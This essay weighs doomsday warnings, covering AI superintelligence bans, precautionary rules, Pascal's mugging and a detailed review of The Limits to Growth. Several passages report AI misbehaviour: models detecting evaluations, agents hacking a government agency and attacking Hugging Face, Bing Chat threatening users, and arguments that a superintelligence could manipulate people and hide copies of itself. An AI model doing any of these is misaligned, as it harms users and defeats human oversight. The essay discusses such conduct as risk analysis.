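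The share of risk a ban would remove is just as uncertain, because a ban works only if the countries able to build the machine obey it. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI but reached no agreement to slow its development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Trump also told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. If one country imposed a ban alone, developers might move elsewhere. But campaigning for a worldwide treaty requires few resources and could be worthwhile even with a small chance of success.

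Measures that governments can reverse are also cheaper than they first appear. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year for ten years. If officials review it after two years, and there is a 90 per cent chance they will find it unnecessary and repeal it, its expected cost is $2 billion for the first two years plus a tenth of the remaining $8 billion, or $2.8 billion instead of $10 billion. This saving depends on governments repealing rules they no longer need, and a treaty with its own inspectors might outlast the reason for it.

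Some measures are worth taking even if the warning is false. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses the argument that, because AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or malice, governments can address those failings and spend little on studying AI takeovers. Torben Swoboda and the other philosophers who wrote it reply that people may need to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. But the argument still supports measures against recklessness and malice, because they also prevent ordinary accidents and crimes. A reader can count that benefit in the measures' favor.

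### Precaution when nobody trusts the probabilities

Some philosophers have looked for a rule that doesn't require knowing how likely a catastrophe is. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas proposed giving the bad prognosis priority over the good one whenever humanity's existence is at stake. He held that people may risk their own lives but never the existence of humanity.

Under this rule, a doomsday author only has to show that the catastrophe he warns of is a serious possibility. But the ban he proposes could also lead to catastrophe. An opponent can describe a nuclear war started by a strike on a data centre, or a future plague that only a banned machine could have stopped. To choose between the two predictions, a reader has to ask which is more likely, and the rule was meant to avoid that question.

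In 2006, Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule, a version of maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd if applied to every decision. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a dull job who must refuse a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash. Gardiner borrowed three conditions from John Rawls to exclude such cases. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the cautious option's worst outcome, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that they should consider only realistic outcomes. His rule doesn't apply to the New Yorker, who knows roughly how safe flying is and cares a lot about the better job.

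Superintelligence meets some of these conditions better than others. Estimates of the risk differ enormously, and nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable. But a patient with an incurable disease may care very much about what advanced AI could discover. Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with their critics about whether extinction by AI is a realistic outcome. A moratorium without military strikes would fit Gardiner's rule better than the 2025 book's proposal, because the moratorium's worst outcome is easier to accept.

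The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If regulators block a new drug, they prevent its side effects but may let patients die of the disease. A ban on the insecticide DDT protects birds but can expose people to malaria. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

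Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that forbids whatever might cause serious harm. It is weaker against Gardiner's rule, which compares the worst outcome of each option and so always permits at least one. Sunstein accepts a limited form of maximin for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided people also weigh the downsides of the precautions.

### Pascal's mugging

The expected-loss rule can give unreasonable answers when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom published a version two years later. In Bostrom's story, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger promises more. If Pascal gives the promise any fixed probability above zero, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look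 like a good bet. By the same reasoning, anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could dictate government policy.

One proposed limit is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. But small risks add up. Someone who ran a separate risk of that size every day for twenty years would have a 52 per cent chance of dying in that time.

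Another limit caps how good or bad any outcome can be, so the mugger soon gains nothing by promising more. The drawback is that, near the cap, a disaster that kills twenty billion people counts as hardly worse than one that kills ten billion.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a third limit, on the probability of the mugger's claim. Very few people can ever decide the fate of billions, so the more lives the mugger says depend on Pascal, the less probable his story is. Yudkowsky objected that somebody who applied this limit strictly would still disbelieve the claim after seeing excellent evidence for it. Philosophers have not agreed on any of these limits.

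A reader can consider a 1 per cent risk without settling the matter. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 830. American officials clean up toxic waste sites to bring one person's lifetime risk of cancer below one in 10,000. Pascal's mugging is a different kind of argument, in which an author concedes that a catastrophe is almost impossible but multiplies its probability by trillions of people who might live in the future. A reader can check for this by repeating the calculation with only people alive today. The $16 trillion figure passes this test because it includes no one else.

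### Waiting has risks too

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that governments face when the evidence is thin. Acting early may entrench rules that do nothing or cause harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy.

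Waiting makes most sense if the evidence will arrive before the danger and leave enough time to act. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it will. AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Companies don't share much of what they know. Models have also become more likely to detect when they are being tested, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. If convincing evidence is two years away and a law takes another three, a government that waits for the evidence won't have the law in place for five years.

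Better evidence arrived in 2026. When the assessment came out in February, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In September a United Nations scientific panel that he co-chairs reported on the summer's attack on Hugging Face. He said the three conditions for losing control had now come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports the panel's view that stopping this attack doesn't prove people can reliably control AI agents.

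The two documents define loss of control differently. In February, Bengio and colleagues used the term for situations in which nobody has a clear way to regain control, and judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause one. The panel uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The July attack is much closer to the panel's definition than to the February one, because people stopped it. Part of the apparent change between February and September therefore comes from the change in definition.

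Demanding too much evidence can also make evidence harder to get. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

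Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label is a process rule. Limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, Britain had only one in place in February 2025, a government institute that studies AI risks.

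The paper is partly a reply to Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who want strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Both would ask for much more evidence before a worldwide ban, which is about as substantive and committal as a rule can be, than before a register of models.

Casper and colleagues also warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. These examples have the same weakness as the coffee scare, since the authors chose cases in which the danger was real. A better way to judge a call for more evidence is to ask what finding would be enough, who is looking for it and when they expect to have it.

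Waiting would do little harm if people could be sure of stopping a dangerous machine later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses several versions of this hope. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without human help, which leaves many chances to reconsider. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and switch it off.

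Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could persuade people to help it, break into the systems it needed and hide copies of itself. They see more promise in stopping before anyone builds one, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for that institute.

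Their reply about switching the machine off assumes that greater intelligence would bring all these powers, which Pinker disputes. Their doubts about recognition get some support from the events of 2026. OpenAI, for example, was apparently slow to recognise its own agents in the July attack. According to the Center for AI Safety, Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government agency in June. People can evidently intervene against systems of this kind, but the public may not learn that there was anything to stop until months later.

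Governments and companies can shorten that delay by deciding now which observation will trigger which measure. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, some of which set out restrictions for models that reach certain abilities. Most of these commitments are voluntary. They place little burden on a company until a model reaches the trigger, so even a reader who thinks the risk is low can support them. But she should ask whether anyone outside the company can check that the trigger has been reached.

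## The whole procedure applied to The Limits to Growth

Readers can now test *The Limits to Growth* against half a century of data. In the book, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) warned that population and industry would probably collapse within a hundred years if both kept growing as they had been. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy industrialists, scientists and officials. The book sold more than 30 million copies in 30 languages, according to *Reducing consumption key to a sustainable future* (2008), a press release about research at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

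### How World3 works

The Limits to Growth bases its warning on a computer model called World3. The model calculates how five quantities change together between 1900 and 2100: population, capital (such as factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. All are totals or averages for the whole world. The model treats all metals and fuels as a single "resource", and its pollution consists of long-lived substances such as lead, mercury and DDT.

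The equations form feedback loops, chains of causes that lead back to where they started. In a positive loop, an increase leads to a further increase. More people have more babies, who later have babies themselves, and more factories make more machines, some of which go into new factories. Negative loops hold growth back. A larger population has more deaths, and a larger stock of machines has more that wear out. Around 1970 the positive loops were much stronger than the negative ones. Population was growing by 2.1 per cent a year and industrial output by about 7 per cent. A quantity's doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by its percentage growth rate, so population would double in 33 years and output in 10.

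Other links join these loops. Food and health care lower the death rate, and higher incomes gradually lower the birth rate. Industry causes pollution, which shortens lives and damages harvests. As resources run down, extracting the same amount takes more capital.

Many of these effects come late. In a separate study of DDT, members of the team calculated what would happen if its use began to fall in 1970 and ended by 2000. The amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Such delays do little harm while change is slow, just as a driver who sees hazards late can stay safe by driving slowly. But when growth is fast, the economy can pass a limit before anyone feels the effects.

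For the "standard run", Meadows and colleagues assumed that the world would go on working as it had since 1900, and that it had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the run, industry grows and uses up the richest ores and fuels. Extracting the rest takes more and more capital, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually machines wear out faster than industry can replace them, and output falls. Farms that depend on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel then produce less food. Population keeps rising for a while, because so many young people are reaching the age of parenthood, until hunger and poor health care push the death rate up.

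The team then changed the assumptions to see whether technology could prevent the collapse.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| The same, with recycling that cuts resource use per product to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per product also cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with farm yields also doubled | Pollution |
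| The same, with perfect birth control as well | All three, before 2100 |
| Constant population from 1975 and constant capital from 1990, with cleaner and less wasteful technology | A deliberate halt, with no collapse by 2100 |

Holding population constant was not enough by itself, because industry kept growing until resources ran short.

### What a reader could have judged in 1972

Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without knowing exactly when or where. But they also wrote that, without a major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and that a sudden decline was the most probable result. Readers were therefore right to treat these conclusions as forecasts, with a condition and a deadline, but wrong to treat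 the graphs that way, because the computer runs are scenarios. The Club of Rome itself later used the word "forecast" in the title of a summary, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021).

The comparison with a ball is weak, because people know from experience how balls behave, and nobody had seen a world economy rise and fall. A reader could also have crossed out United Nations Secretary-General U Thant's warning, in the introduction, that governments had perhaps ten years left to act. The graphs needed caution too, because a smooth curve from a computer looks precise, even though the team knew the values only approximately and left out the vertical scales for that reason. The equations were to appear in a later technical report, so a reader in 1972 could not check them.

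The argument has four main premises:

1. People will not deliberately stop population and industry from growing.
2. The Earth can support only so much of either, and technology can raise that limit only by a fixed amount.
3. Warning signs will come too late for people to respond in time.
4. Growth beyond the limit will end in a collapse instead of levelling off.

The forecast is conditional on the first premise, so its probability is the product of the probabilities given to the other three. If "most probable" means more than 50 per cent, those three have to average at least 79 per cent. A reader who gave them 50, 60 and 50 per cent would get 15 per cent.

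Parts of the mechanism had good independent support. Demographers understood how a young population keeps growing, and chemists could follow DDT through the food chain. But how much damage pollution would do was mostly a guess. The team drew a curve in which ten times as much pollution hardly shortens lives and a hundred times as much shortens them greatly. They tried other curves and reported that they made no real difference to the overall pattern.

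Meadows and colleagues said they had been optimistic wherever they were unsure, and pointed out that they had ignored wars and epidemics. But they had also left out most of the ways people might respond to a crisis, which could make the runs too gloomy. They admitted that they couldn't imagine how societies would behave during a collapse, and so claimed each run was valid only until growth ends. Even a reader who trusts the model up to that point therefore has no forecast of how many people would die.

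Readers could check some of the book's forecasts early. Meadows and colleagues expected about 7 billion people by 2000 unless the death rate rose sharply. They also expected a "desperate land shortage" before then if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same. But the standard run shows mostly growth until 2000, which nearly everyone else also expected.

The mechanism also implies that resources should become more expensive to obtain before output falls. The team reported that the price of lead had risen by 300 per cent in 30 years. General prices in the United States had nearly tripled over the same period, so if the lead figure was not adjusted for inflation, inflation accounts for most of the rise.

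### The critics and the modellers' replies

Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) reviewed the book for The New York Times that April, in a piece also titled "The Limits to Growth". They called the book "an empty and misleading work" and summed it up as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". They objected most to how the model treated technology. Population and industry could grow exponentially, but technology could improve only by fixed amounts, so they argued that the team had built the collapse into the model's assumptions.

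The formula that Meadows and colleagues used for reserves shows how much this matters. If a resource would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it will last

ln(rs + 1) ÷ r years.

A supply that would last 250 years at the current rate of use lasts only 60 if use grows at 4 per cent a year. Doubling the resource and cutting use per product to a quarter makes the supply effectively eight times as large, but it still lasts only 110 years. If technology instead cut use per product by about 3 per cent every year, total use would grow at only 1 per cent and the original supply would last 125 years. At 5 per cent, total use would shrink each year and the supply would never run out. The two sides therefore disagreed less about whether the Earth is finite than about how long technology could keep improving.

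The reviewers wrote that "technical progress shows no sign of slowing down". That was fair, but it didn't show that progress would continue for a century. They also understated what the model allowed, saying that new mining methods and recycling could at most double the reserves, when one run had the eightfold improvement.

Their other main complaint was that World3 has no prices. In real markets, a shortage raises the price, and people then use less, search for more and find substitutes. Meadows and colleagues had partly answered this in the book with a separate model of chromium that included costs and substitutes. Known reserves would last 420 years at the current rate of use and 95 if use kept growing exponentially. The model's figure was 125 years. That reply helps only if the team had judged correctly how well substitutes and new technology would work.

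The reviewers themselves forecast that people would "probably" be using power from nuclear fusion within 50 years. In 2022 no power station ran on fusion. This counts against their optimism about energy but doesn't justify the model's fixed limits.

The economist William Nordhaus published a more technical critique in 1973, subtitled "Measurement Without Data". It criticized *World Dynamics* (1971), in which the MIT engineer Jay Forrester described an earlier version of the model. Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, considers the critique an attack on both books. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not drawn his equations from statistics, and that his treatment of population conflicted with evidence that population growth slows as countries get rich. When Nordhaus changed the assumptions about population, technology and substitution, the model produced very different futures.

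Forrester, Low and Mass replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974) that Nordhaus had taken the effect of income with everything else held fixed and compared it with real countries, in which food, crowding and much else also differ. That is a reasonable defence of the population equations, but it doesn't explain why readers should accept Forrester's assumptions about technology. The complaint about population also applies less to World3, because Meadows and colleagues used figures from many countries to link higher incomes with lower birth rates.

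According to *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, a Spanish edition of interviews about the book, Nordhaus gave the modellers some credit for making explicit and quantitative what people had previously grasped only as an impression. Meadows and colleagues defended their work similarly, arguing that politicians would use some model of the future anyway and that critics can examine a written one. But Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

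Another dispute is about how easily changes to the model's numbers prevent the collapse. Meadows and colleagues claimed that even fairly large changes rarely alter the general pattern. Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, a hostile blog post, claims that changing just three parameters by 10 per cent prevents the collapse. Such small changes could have a large effect because growth is a small difference between two large flows. Suppose investment adds 12 per cent to industrial capital each year and wear removes 7 per cent, so that capital grows by 5 per cent. If investment is a tenth lower and wear a tenth higher, growth falls to 3.1 per cent. Industry then approaches the limits much more slowly, and the negative feedback loops have more time to work.

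Donella Meadows later said, in a passage quoted by EncycloReader, that she had "great confidence" in the model's basic conclusions about instability and somewhat less in the structure of its feedback loops. If small changes to the model's numbers can prevent the collapse, she was too confident even in those conclusions.

### What happened after 1972

The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so the figure of 7 billion was about 15 per cent too high. The desperate land shortage didn't happen, because farmers grew much more on each hectare. That does not refute the warning, which depended on the land needed per person staying the same.

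Critics often mock the book's table of reserves, which showed gold running out in nine years. Meadows and colleagues presented these figures as the result of a simple calculation and said that real supplies would depend on much more. Copper is a fairer test, and the table showed it running out in 21 years, or in 48 if reserves proved five times as large. By the early 2020s, the copper mined since 1970 and the known remaining reserves did add up to roughly five times the reserves listed in the table. But copper use had grown only about half as fast as the table assumed, so plenty remained.

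In the first detailed comparison, *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) compared data on population, food, industrial production, pollution and resources with three runs of the model: the standard run, one with many new technologies, and one with a stabilised world. The standard run fitted best. Turner (2014) notes that the modellers had calibrated it on data from 1900 to 1970, so the later data were a real test. The fit counts in the book's favour, especially against critics who had dismissed the model as worthless.

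The comparison isn't much evidence for a collapse, though. The stabilised run assumed policies starting in 1975 that nobody adopted, so it was bound to fit the data badly whether or not the theory was right. None of the three runs let technology improve without a fixed limit, which was the most important rival view. Smithsonian magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* nevertheless reported that the research supported the conclusion that "the world is on track for disaster".

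Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four runs of a 2005 version of World3. The data covered population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, resources, pollution, human welfare and ecological footprint. Two runs fitted best, one with twice the resources and one with many new technologies. In both, growth stops within about a decade, but only the run with twice the resources ends in a collapse, caused by pollution. The run with the smallest declines fitted worst, but Herrington reports that the differences were rarely big and "sometimes insignificant".

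Turner's data fit the standard run better than the run with new technologies, but the latter is now one of the two best fits. The change may come from newer data, the revised model or different ways of measuring the same things. Differences in measurement are a serious possibility because, as Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) point out in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, it is hard to determine the amounts of nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution from the available data.

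Pollution shows the problem clearly. Turner used carbon dioxide to represent it, which has risen steadily. DDT and lead from petrol are closer to what Meadows and colleagues described, and people now release much less of both. Even the rise in carbon dioxide doesn't test the step that causes the collapse in the model, because it can't show whether Meadows and colleagues guessed correctly how pollution would damage health and harvests.

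In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) repeatedly adjusted the settings of the 2005 model until its results came closer to the data, rather than choosing among existing runs. The new run still ends in overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. Relative to their old values, the settings that changed most were how long industrial capital lasts, how long pollution takes to have an effect, and how long it takes to develop land for cities and industry. Nebel and colleagues have shown that the model can match recent history and still collapse, but not that the real economy will, since they fitted the model to years of growth and kept the same basic loops for the years after.

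### Why a good fit says little about the collapse

A run that ends in collapse and one that levels off can be almost identical until shortly before they part. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, and an observation falls exactly on one of two runs, it favours that run by a likelihood ratio of

e^(d² ÷ 2σ²),

where d is the gap between the runs and σ the typical error. Suppose the runs put industrial output at 100 and 103, with a typical error of 5. An observation of 100 favours the first by only 1.2 to 1. If the gap later grows to 20, an equally good match favours it by about 3,000 to 1. One year of data after the runs have parted can therefore be worth more than decades of data from before.

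That period is now beginning. In the standard run, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience. World industrial output was still growing in 2024. This doesn't clearly refute the forecast, because Meadows and colleagues said the exact timing meant little, and Nebel and colleagues moved the peaks later. But readers should decide now how much delay they will accept. Suppose a reader thinks the forecast of collapse has a 30 per cent chance of being right. She also thinks that if it is right, there is a 10 per cent chance that output per person will still be rising in 2040, and that if it is wrong, the chance is 85 per cent. If output per person is still rising in 2040, she should lower her 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

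### The verdicts then and now

| Step | Verdict in 1972 | Verdict today |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A conditional forecast with a deadline of 100 years | The same, but the first declines are now due |
| Storytelling | Graphs look precise, and the equations are not yet out | Anyone can inspect and run the model |
| Premises | The fixed limit on technology is the most doubtful | Still disputed, and population growth has slowed without a collapse |
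| Mechanism | Good support for loops and delays, little for the amount of damage | Better data, but the damage is still uncertain |
| Early predictions | Mostly growth until 2000, which rivals also expected | A good fit to growth, with little evidence about collapse |
| Action | Pollution control and birth control, but no halt to industrial growth | The same, with more urgency about carbon dioxide |

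The expected-loss rule determines which actions were justified. Cleaner factories and access to contraception were worth having even if no collapse was coming, and Passell and colleagues also wanted direct controls on pollution. Halting industrial growth would have cost far more, especially in poor countries. Meadows and colleagues hoped that people would share wealth more equally once growth stopped, but admitted that this was not assured.

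A reader who followed the procedure would not have given weight to the wrong events. Nordhaus (1992) recalls that the sharp rise in oil prices after 1973 helped the debate about growth find an eager audience. But Arab producers had cut supplies for political reasons, which they could have done whether or not World3 was right. The reader would also have known that the survival of gold mining did not refute the book, and would not have treated it as a repeat of *The Population Bomb*, which had predicted mass starvation within a decade.

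Comparing the book with its best-known critics to find where they differed would have misled a reader about population. The critics also thought that population, if unchecked, would probably double by 2000. Birth rates fell faster than either side expected, and comparing two theories can't reveal a mistake they share.

She would probably also have spent too much time on metals, because the standard run collapses for lack of resources and the reserves were easy to check. The book spends only about two pages on carbon dioxide, which has turned out to be one of the most serious dangers it mentions. Meadows and colleagues hoped that nuclear power would stop carbon dioxide from rising before it measurably affected the climate. She could have avoided this mistake by treating resources, food and each kind of pollution as separate warnings, each with its own probability, so that good news about copper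 did not make her less worried about carbon dioxide.
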